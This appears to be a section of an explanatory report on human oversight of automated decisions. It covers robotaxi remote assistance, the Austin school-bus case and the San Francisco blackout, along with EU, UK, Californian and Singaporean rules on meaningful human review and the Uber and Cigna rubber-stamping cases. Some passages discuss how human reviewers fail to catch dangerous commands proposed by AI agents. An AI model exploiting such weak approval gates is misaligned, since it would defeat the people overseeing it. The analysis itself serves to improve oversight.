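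The software treats the reply as advice. In one of Waymo's videos, an assistant proposes a path, but the software has detected a cyclist who is about to cross it, so the vehicle waits. When the road clears, the vehicle backs up to make room. The assistant then proposes that it rejoin the road, and it does. Waymo says it tests every software release to check that the vehicle rejects unsafe paths.

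While it waits for an answer, the vehicle normally keeps making its own decisions. Unlike an AI agent at an approval gate, a Waymo can continue without the answer if, for example, the van blocking its lane drives off. Waymo says that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, and that answers take "a matter of seconds" on average. But some questions keep the vehicle stopped while it waits, and these caused the trouble in San Francisco.

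Waymo says its assistants never drive, but one of its tools comes close to letting them. If a vehicle has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the assistants are drivers in a real sense, though not full remote operators. The label matters because California regulates remote drivers more strictly than remote assistants.

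### Approving a plan, or taking the controls

At Motional, another robotaxi developer, the vehicle typically stops first. It then sends an assistant a description of the situation and its proposed plan. The assistant approves the plan or suggests a different path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked pick-up area. The software checks the surroundings again when it executes the plan, and the vehicle does not move if something is in the way.

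Motional's assistants review a ready-made plan, so they have less to work out than someone who must interpret a row of cones, but the plan also encourages them to agree. The fact-checking raters who saw a verdict tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Motional reports no crash or near-miss that its remote assistance contributed to. However, its vehicles typically operate with a person on board, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Markey, so a second person is there to catch a bad approval.

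Motional's letter also shows how such requests can become rarer. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After the company improved lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, that share fell to about 6%. These figures don't show how far the total number of requests fell. Plans that assistants have reviewed can also serve as training data.

Tesla, which has run a robotaxi service in Austin since June 2025, gives its remote staff much more power. They can change the vehicle's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, lock or unlock the doors, restart its systems and change its destination. As a last resort, they can drive it. They may take control only when the vehicle is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software caps their speed at 10 mph. The software also checks the connection quality and the vehicle's condition before it accepts any commands.

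Tesla presents remote driving as a way to move a badly placed vehicle without waiting for a field worker or the police. This is an advantage over advice alone, which can't move a vehicle whose software finds no safe path. But once a person is driving, the software no longer protects anyone by keeping the vehicle stopped, and the connection has to be fast enough for steering.

### Milliseconds and seconds

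Markey asked each company for its average and worst delays between vehicle and assistant. The table combines the letters with figures that his office obtained later. A dash means that neither source gives a figure.

| Company | What the remote worker can do | Typical one-way delay | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, propose a lane or path | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (overseas) | – |
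| May Mobility | Approve or suggest a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | Approve or replace the vehicle's plan | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | – |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | – |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Give information or advice | – | – |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge, drive at up to 10 mph | – | – |

These delays matter a great deal for remote driving. If somebody drove a car at 35 mph over a link as slow as Waymo's overseas one, the picture would reach the driver a quarter of a second late, and the command to brake would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. The car would travel almost eight metres in that half second, not counting the driver's reaction time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but says that nobody has established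 a safe limit for remote assistance.

Waymo and Senator Markey disagree about how much distance affects delay. Waymo says that the route through the network matters far more than the mileage, and that its two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office replies that Waymo's overseas link is two-thirds slower than its domestic one. Both are right, but the overseas link adds only a fifth of a second to a round trip, while the assistant needs several seconds to look and answer.

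Those seconds are the larger risk, because the scene can change while the assistant is thinking. The software can protect against this by checking the answer against current sensor data when the answer arrives. May Mobility's system also rejects expired commands, which is equivalent to agent software refusing a stale approval.

If the link fails completely, the default is for the vehicle to stop somewhere safe. Waymo says its vehicles can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks would leave the freeway if nobody answered. Motional's vehicles move to a safe position or stay in one. Markey's office objects that this approach assumes the vehicle can always reach a safe place without help.

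### Who answers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 vehicles. They worked at four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, with about half of them in each country. If one site fails, the system passes its work to another. The Event Response Team, senior staff who all work in the United States, handles collisions, contact with the police and towing.

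Waymo requires assistants to have a driving licence and at least five years with a clean record, and to pass a criminal background check and tests for drugs, colour vision and spatial recognition. Assistants in the Philippines may hold a Philippine licence, and they learn the road rules of the places where the vehicles drive. Training includes simulations built from recorded events, and each type of request has its own certification test. Assistants must recertify every six months.

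Software enforces these qualifications by limiting each assistant's account to the tools that person is certified to use. Assistants cannot access the system that keeps the certificates. They log in with a hardware security device, on company computers, over encrypted connections. Waymo bans personal phones and other devices from the operations floor.

Shift lengths and breaks differ between companies. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus half an hour for lunch. Tesla's staff typically spend 7.5 hours in the seat, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Aurora uses 12-hour day and night shifts on three or four days a week. Waymo gives nine-hour shifts as examples, and its assistants can log out whenever they feel tired. The system then gives their next request to somebody else.

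None of the companies reports how accuracy changes over a shift, so we cannot tell whether Aurora's long shifts are worse than May Mobility's short ones. Hours may also be the wrong measure, because Anthropic's testers caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start of a session, and a remote assistant might get 50 requests within an hour on a busy evening.

Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time, and supervisors review a sample of their work. An assistant who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain. Assistants therefore have reasons both to hurry and to be careful, and it is hard to know which are stronger without an error rate, which Waymo doesn't publish. The auditor TÜV SÜD examined the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry code of practice, but Waymo's description of the audit covers training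 and procedures, not how often assistants answered correctly.

All seven companies say they log or record remote sessions. Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the tool and ties the recording to that person's ID. May Mobility adds each suggestion to the vehicle's log and records assistants' screens throughout their shifts, but it doesn't keep the raw video feed after a session. The screen recordings can help an investigator tell whether an assistant was careless or had a bad view, which the assistant's answer alone doesn't show.

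### A wrong answer about a school bus

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, described one such answer in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers approaching from either direction on a road like this one to stop.

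An empty Waymo approaching from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

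The software had done the right thing before it asked for help, and the handoff introduced an error instead of catching one. The (1 − p)·f·M term in the routing rule represents this kind of error. The NTSB hasn't said why the assistant answered as they did, what the video showed, or how long the assistant looked at it.

Markey's office says the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, although Waymo's examples of refused advice concern paths, which the vehicle can check against its sensors. The road past the bus was presumably clear, so a collision check would have found nothing wrong. The software had asked for a fact it could not confidently determine itself, so it had little basis for rejecting the reply.

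The vehicle could still have given its own reading some weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software is 90% sure a bus's signals are on, and that assistants answer "No" for 5% of buses with active signals and 98% of the others. In 1,000 such cases, 900 buses have active signals. Assistants answer "No" for 45 of these and for 98 of the other 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is 45 in 143, or 31%, so the vehicle should stay where it is because children may be boarding. If the software had been only 50% sure, the chance would be about 5%.

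Waymo has not published how its software weighs an assistant's answer against its own estimate. A simpler safeguard would be to require a second assistant to agree with a "No", because a wrong "No" could send the vehicle past children in the road, while a wrong "Yes" only makes it wait for a minute. Waymo could also tell the assistant in the question that the vehicle will drive on after a "No". The wording quoted by the NTSB mentions only the bus.

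In its report, the Office asks whether the assistant lacked an American licence or had a slow connection. Those concerns apply more to Waymo's overseas staff than to this assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan. One case can't show that overseas assistants are as good as domestic ones, but it shows that basing assistants in the United States doesn't guarantee good help.

The incident was one of a series. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least two dozen violations in Austin. Waymo replied that its vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week, that none of the events in question involved a collision, and that its vehicles do better than human drivers. The January incident happened after Waymo had finished a software fix on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. According to the NTSB, the software had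 stopped the vehicle and a person's answer released it. A recall can correct that only if it changes the question the software sends or how it uses the reply.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB later added an incident of 25 March to its investigation. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. It is not known how many of the incidents involved an assistant.

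Assistants also help after something has gone wrong. In Santa Monica, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The vehicle stopped in the traffic lane. The NTSB says an assistant in Novi called the emergency services and later gave the vehicle directions to the curb.

### When hundreds of vehicles ask at once

The companies do not publish how often their vehicles ask for help, so any capacity calculation has to assume a rate. Suppose each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles sends one request an hour that a person has to answer, and each answer takes 40 seconds. One assistant could answer 90 requests an hour, and 70 assistants could answer 6,300. The 3,000 requests would keep them busy about 48% of the time, leaving plenty of spare capacity for ordinary busy periods.

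Now suppose the power fails in part of a city and 800 vehicles there start to meet dark traffic lights. Each vehicle reaches one every two minutes and asks for confirmation at every fifth, so it sends six requests an hour. Together the 800 vehicles send 4,800 an hour, and the other 2,200 vehicles still send one each. The total of 7,000 an hour is 700 more than the assistants can handle. After 18 minutes, a new request waits two minutes for an answer, and after an hour it waits almost seven.

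On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, that 829 of its vehicles spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM. The software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases it asks a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the vehicle stays where it is until someone answers.

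For the first five hours, this worked without notable trouble. At about 5 PM, the number of requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Some vehicles sat at dark intersections and added to the congestion. At about 5:55 PM, Waymo suspended its service and began to park vehicles or call them back to depots. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

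Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area. More than 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself, so at most 63 needed someone to fetch the vehicle. Waymo also knows of two vehicles that first responders had to move. It warns that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so the count overstates the effect of slow answers to requests for help. The company has not published the number of requests or the longest wait, which would measure that effect directly.

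Waiting was a reasonable safe default for one vehicle at one intersection, but a poor one for hundreds of vehicles, because a stopped car obstructs the others. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. To clear such a jam, somebody may have to release particular vehicles first, which is difficult if the system handles each request separately. The invented calculation leaves this out. It also ignores that a vehicle stuck at one dark signal can't reach the next and send another request, which slightly reduces the number of requests.

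Waymo now has an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly, so staff can act sooner. Staff can also now mark a region as having no power, which gives the vehicles there the reason the signals are dark and reduces the number of requests. In the invented example, if vehicles sent a request at every twentieth dark signal instead of every fifth, the total would fall from 7,000 to 3,400 requests an hour, or 54% of capacity. If the total stayed at 7,000, Waymo would need at least 78 assistants working nonstop to handle them all.

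Marking the region works because the requests all had much the same cause. Staff can confirm the power outage once for every vehicle in the area. But only a look at the particular intersection can settle whether it is safe to cross now.

The change also removes some human checks. Waymo says it introduced these confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, when its fleet was small enough for them to be practical. If assistants almost always answered "go ahead", the checks delayed traffic for little benefit. But if they often answered "wait", removing the checks reduces congestion and raises the risk of collisions. Waymo must have the assistants' answers in its logs, but it has not published them.

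Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says it tracks how busy its assistants are in real time. If they approach their limit during a surge, it can call in more assistants, move sessions to another centre, or reduce the number of robotaxis available. The last measure keeps vehicles in proportion to the people who support them, whereas Waymo stopped its service almost an hour after its surge began. Zoox has not reported how its approach worked in a large emergency.

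### Markey's findings and the new rules

The report from Markey's office found that all seven companies refused to say how often assistants intervene. It also found that Waymo is the only company that uses assistants overseas and the only one where a substantial share of assistants lack an American driving licence. Delays vary by company, and there is no common standard. Every company said that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the school-bus case puts that in doubt.

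On the first finding, Waymo called the frequency of requests a trade secret and said the raw number is not very informative, since the software resolves most requests itself. May Mobility said the companies' figures would not be comparable. Both arguments have some merit for ranking the companies by how well they drive. But to predict what will happen in the next power cut, a city needs to know how many requests hold a vehicle in place and how many of those the staff can answer in an hour.

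Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance. His office also promised a bill on assistants' location, delays and qualifications. His AV Safety Data Act would make companies report unplanned stoppages. A separate bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require remote assistants for driverless trucks to work in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026).

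California went further in 2026, when its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules that require remote assistants to hold a valid driving licence and meet training standards. The department first proposed a special permit for both remote assistants and remote drivers, but the final rule requires it only for remote drivers, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Companies must also report vehicle immobilisations, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

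A state law, SB 1246, followed on 30 September 2026, and most of its requirements are due to take effect on 1 July 2028. The version that passed the state Senate would have required assistants to work in the United States and hold a California licence, and would have set staffing standards, according to EIN Presswire's *Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 Strengthening Oversight and Public Safety Standards*. In the final law, the location and licence rules apply to remote drivers, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Waymo's assistants in the Philippines give advice and don't drive, so these rules don't appear to cover them.

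Other parts of the law address what went wrong in San Francisco. During a fleetwide failure, a company must immediately tell local authorities where its vehicles are and in what condition. If a vehicle blocks emergency services for more than 30 minutes, the city or county can sue for up to $10,000. Companies must also have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that may run at once. The summary covers communications but not staff, so it is unclear whether a company with enough connections but too few assistants would comply.

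## What the law counts as a real human review

In Europe, Britain and California, a decision with real human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions, or outside the strictest of them. A company whose automated decision harms someone can therefore reply that an employee checked it. Courts and regulators have had to work out what a reviewer must do for that check to count, and what the company must be able to prove afterwards.

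Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such decisions if a contract with the person requires them, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

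Under guidelines that European data protection authorities first adopted in 2017, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee merely clicks "confirm" at the end of the process. As Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, human involvement counts under the guidelines only if it is more than symbolic and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

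### Four closed accounts

The best-known case applying that test involves four drivers whose accounts Uber closed for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber's messages to three of the drivers gave no details of the alleged behaviour, while its message to the other driver described it. Uber told all four that the decision was final.

Software called ERAF had flagged the drivers by applying dozens of rules. Uber said that a specialised team of people then investigated each flag, using internal protocols and the team's own experience. WageIndicator's *March 2021* records that Uber closed an account only if two members of the team agreed. De Clercq, another law firm, reports that a court in Amsterdam relied on Uber's explanation in 2021 when it found that the human intervention had been meaningful.

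On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite result on the same procedure for drivers 1, 2 and 4. Uber had described how its team in Cracow worked, but according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* it gave no examples or case numbers. It also did not show that anyone had spoken to the three drivers, or otherwise let them give their side, before closing their accounts. The court concluded that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers. The closures therefore counted as solely automated, and Uber had breached Article 22.

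Driver 3 lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved.

A conversation doesn't prove that anyone weighed what the driver said, and a careful reviewer might have cleared or found against the other three drivers from their trip data alone. But only Uber could know whether its reviewers had considered the cases carefully. If the court had accepted a description of the procedure as proof, any company with a written protocol would have won.

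Uber requires two employees to agree, but the second signature may add little protection. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands they saw. If two reviewers each let through wrong closures at that rate, and their mistakes were independent, about 75% of the wrong closures would still get both signatures. Better evidence for Uber would have been a count of the flags its team dismissed, along with a record of what the two employees looked at in each driver's case and what each concluded.

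The ruling also decided what information the drivers were entitled to. The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information" about the logic of automated decisions, and the court held that this covers the factors considered and their respective weight at an aggregate level. The information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons for the decision. Uber argued that disclosure would expose its trade secrets and, as BDK Advokati notes, its anti-fraud procedures. The court held that this could justify withholding some details but not everything. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply, and the resulting penalty was €584,000, according to Eurofound (2023), an EU agency.

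Metikoš welcomes that part of the ruling but criticises the court for holding that the right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, which is why it refused driver 3's request. Under this rule, a company that adds a real reviewer owes less explanation than one that adds a token reviewer, even if the software's score decided the case in practice. The Austrian data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš prefers that reading. The objection is a good one from the point of view of the person affected, who needs the reasons whether or not a reviewer agreed with them.

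### A suspension is a decision too

The 2023 case concerned permanent closures. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for temporary suspensions. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a 2020 complaint by a human rights association on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found that no person took part when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings.

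Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the suspicions included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Uber replied that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed such accounts permanently without human review. It also denied automating any permanent removal and said it would appeal. It called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it understates how many people the decision concerns.

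This matters for anyone who builds a handoff with a safe default, such as blocking the gift card payment. The authority treated Uber's block as a decision, because a suspended driver can't work or earn until somebody lifts the suspension. A reviewer who steps in two days later can end the harm, but the original decision was still automated. A company that wants to suspend people automatically therefore has to fit one of Article 22's exceptions and still give them a quick way to reach a person.

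Other decisions come too often for a person to review each one. In 2026 WIE International, a foundation acting for drivers, brought a class action in the Netherlands claiming that Uber's automated pay-setting and ride allocation also breach Article 22. If a court agrees, Uber could hardly have a person approve every ride offer before a driver sees it. The dispute would then be about the exceptions to Article 22, none of which applies, according to the foundation.

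### When a score is the decision

In the Uber case, one company ran the software and employed the reviewers. Often, though, one firm produces a score and another firm's staff make the decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on such an arrangement in December 2023, in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. She asked SCHUFA what the score was based on. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

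The Court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's reading, only the bank would have had to give the applicant an explanation, which it didn't have because the agency held that information.

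So having a bank employee involved doesn't settle whether a human made the decision. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications with poor scores. Officers at the first bank lend to ten of these applicants, and officers at the second lend to 200 after reading pay slips and calling employers. The first bank's practice looks like the one in the SCHUFA case, while the second bank has a much better argument that its officers decide. But the Court set no percentage, and a low override rate is ambiguous because careful officers would rarely depart from a very accurate score. The information the officers had is probably better evidence. If their screen shows only a score and two buttons, they have to draw strongly on the score.

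In February 2025 the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the firm claims a trade secret, it has to show the material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

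This settles an old argument that Metikoš describes, in which some scholars held that the GDPR required only general information about a system, not an explanation of a particular decision. It also suggests a line to include in the review request. If a fraud system closes accounts at a score of 80 and a driver has 84 because of six cancelled trips, an explanation in the Court's sense could be that the driver would have scored below 80 with only three cancellations. A reviewer who reads that knows to check the cancelled trips and can ask the driver whether the passengers failed to turn up.

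Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The new text would list the conditions under which companies may make solely automated decisions, whereas the current text gives people a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal, which is separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. In August 2026 Reuters still described the GDPR as banning significant decisions made solely by algorithms. The rewrite would make it easier for companies to justify having no reviewer, but it would leave open what counts as a reviewer when a company claims to have one.

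### What a reviewer must have

Newer laws describe the reviewer directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of *high-risk* systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and managing workers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which none of the other laws discussed here mentions. Organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

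These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments delayed them until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. For many systems, it may be enough to have someone who watches the results and can switch the system off. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For many high-risk systems, the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. The draft that Metikoš discussed in 2023 did not include this right.

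Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and changed this part of it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act also reversed the default, so British companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone, except with sensitive data such as health records. They must inform the person, hear their objections, and provide human intervention on request.

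The statute doesn't specify what "meaningful" requires, so the detail comes from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. Under its *Guidance on AI and data protection*, which predates the Act, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, have the authority and competence to go against it, and consider all the available data and additional factors. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, the problem that defeated Uber, their decisions may count as solely automated.

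California's privacy regulations define what counts as human review. From 1 January 2027, businesses have to comply with the rules when they use technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. The rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

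| Rule | Knowledge | Information | Authority | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with the guidelines and the Uber ruling | Competence to change the decision | All the relevant data; in the Uber case, also the driver's side | To change the decision | Evidence of the review in the particular case |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's abilities and limits, automation bias; training | The output and the means to interpret it | To disregard, override, reverse or stop | Automatic logs, which users keep for at least six months |
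| UK 2025 Act, with the regulator's guidance | Competence to go against the system | All available data and further factors | To go against the system | Proof of a genuine assessment |
| California's rules | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | To make or change the decision | None in the definition |

The columns for authority are nearly identical, and the differences are mainly in the other three. Uber's team in Cracow would have met California's definition without contacting a driver or writing down its reasons, provided its members understood ERAF's output, studied it with the trip data and were free to dismiss a flag. But in Amsterdam, the missing contact and case files decided the appeal. A Californian company would still be wise to keep case files, since it might have to convince the regulator that the analysis took place.

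The rules also differ in what a company gains from a good reviewer. Under Article 22 and in California, a real reviewer exempts the decision from the rules on automated decisions, so the company has an incentive to claim one. Under the AI Act, oversight is one of several duties, and a company that fulfils it must still fulfil the others. California is also the most lenient toward systems that only advise. A score that a loan officer analyses and may reject falls outside its rules, while under the SCHUFA ruling the same score may itself count as the decision if the officer nearly always follows it.

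The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a stricter rule for drivers, requiring a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The deadline for member states to write it into national law is 2 December 2026. The rule covers temporary suspensions like those for which the Dutch authority fined Uber. The directive also protects the people who oversee the algorithms from dismissal or discipline for doing that work. Neither Article 14 nor the Californian definition includes this protection.

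### Agents that move money

Those laws start from the person a decision affects, while Singapore's framework starts from the action an AI agent is about to take. On 3 July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a paper proposing Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Fintech News Singapore reports that the authority developed SAFR with banks and financial technology firms, and that it concerns agents that act on their own, for instance by starting payments, submitting trading orders, approving credit applications or filing reports with regulators.

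According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), SAFR covers what the system is authorized to do, how the institution assesses a proposed action before it runs, and what records it keeps to review and repair unintended results. WongPartnership, a Singaporean law firm, adds that SAFR addresses when the institution should bring in a person. The approval gate for the $1,840 refund is similar, with a policy, a check before payment and a stored request.

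SAFR isn't law. Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, so a bank can't breach it as Uber breached Article 22. It may still be the more practical model for an engineer, because it concerns the moment when software can still stop the action, whereas the Amsterdam court could only examine Uber's decisions years after they were made. But a well-designed gate doesn't make the reviewer more careful. A bank in Singapore that stops every large transfer and records every approval may still find that its reviewers approved transfers two seconds apart.

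In Singapore's The Business Times, *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* by Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that a bank should be able to say which risk each human checkpoint reduces. Pan wants banks to collect evidence on where reviewers catch real problems, change the proposed action, or only add delay. He allows that a checkpoint may be needed for accountability even if reviewers seldom intervene. That exception is reasonable for a legal signature, but a bank could use it to justify any checkpoint that isn't shown to reduce risk, so it ought to decide beforehand which checkpoints it keeps for accountability.

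### 1.2 seconds per claim

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, March 2023) describes PXDX, a system used by Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. PXDX compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for that test or procedure. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the system proposed a denial and sent it to a Cigna doctor to sign. The doctors signed in batches, and a former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took about ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

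Internal documents showed that over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At two minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 10,000 hours, enough to occupy roughly 30 doctors full time for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was simple sorting software and not AI, that it sped up payment for common, low-cost services, and that it couldn't deny anyone care because the check took place after treatment. The check couldn't block treatment, but a denial left the patient with the bill. And if matching two codes is enough to decide a claim, the doctor's signature is a formality and the software in effect denied the claims. Cigna would have had trouble saying so, because its plans and state rules required a doctor to decide medical necessity.

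Time per case can show that no real review took place, but it can't show that a review was good. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who spent two minutes on each claim could still have reviewed it badly. The absence of records was decisive in Uber's appeal, whereas Cigna's own records were the evidence against it. A company that logs when each request opens and closes can spot such a problem before a reporter does, if someone checks the log.

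Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, including the argument that a denial by PXDX broke the plans' promise that a medical director would decide. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' account as true, so the ruling didn't establish how the doctors had worked.

State legislators moved faster, and since January 2025 a California law has barred health insurers from letting AI deny or delay care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or other qualified professional must decide, after considering the patient's history and individual circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation. An Arizona law passed in 2025 requires a medical director to personally review each such denial, use independent medical judgment, and not rely solely on any other source's recommendation.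 These laws define the act of reviewing in more detail than the privacy rules do, and signing denials in batches plainly violates them. Neither law sets a minimum review time or requires insurers to publish how often their doctors overturn a proposed denial, so an insurer could lengthen its reviews from 1.2 seconds to 20 and claim to comply.

### Whether the duty protects anyone

Some scholars think that laws of this kind make matters worse. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone. The crumple zone protects the driver, but the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker. One example is Uber's former self-driving unit, whose test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors declined to charge the company and charged the safety operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in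 2023. She had been streaming a television show and was partly to blame, but the NTSB also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people supervise a system that rarely fails.

Green (2022) applies the criticism to legislation in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require, which is to judge when an algorithm is wrong and correct it. Even when human review fails in practice, requiring it lets an agency buy a doubtful system and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. Anthropic's later test with planted commands supports his premise, and a law that relied on those testers would have provided very little protection.

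The company remains liable in court, but that doesn't determine who loses their job. Uber was fined, not its employees in Cracow, and the AI Act puts its duties on the makers and users of a system. Yet Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification after one mistake, and an insurer under pressure could dismiss the doctor who signed fastest, even though its own targets had rewarded speed. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers from discipline if they object, but not if they agree too readily.

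The stronger reply is that the experiments tested only whether people notice errors in material that the software has already chosen for them. When Uber interviewed driver 3, or when the gift card customer wrote that she was travelling, the reviewer received facts that the software didn't have. A driver may know that the detours followed a closed road, which the fraud score wouldn't show. The right to be heard can therefore help even if reviewers are poor at checking algorithms. But it helps only people who use it, and only if the reviewer is free to believe them. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal.

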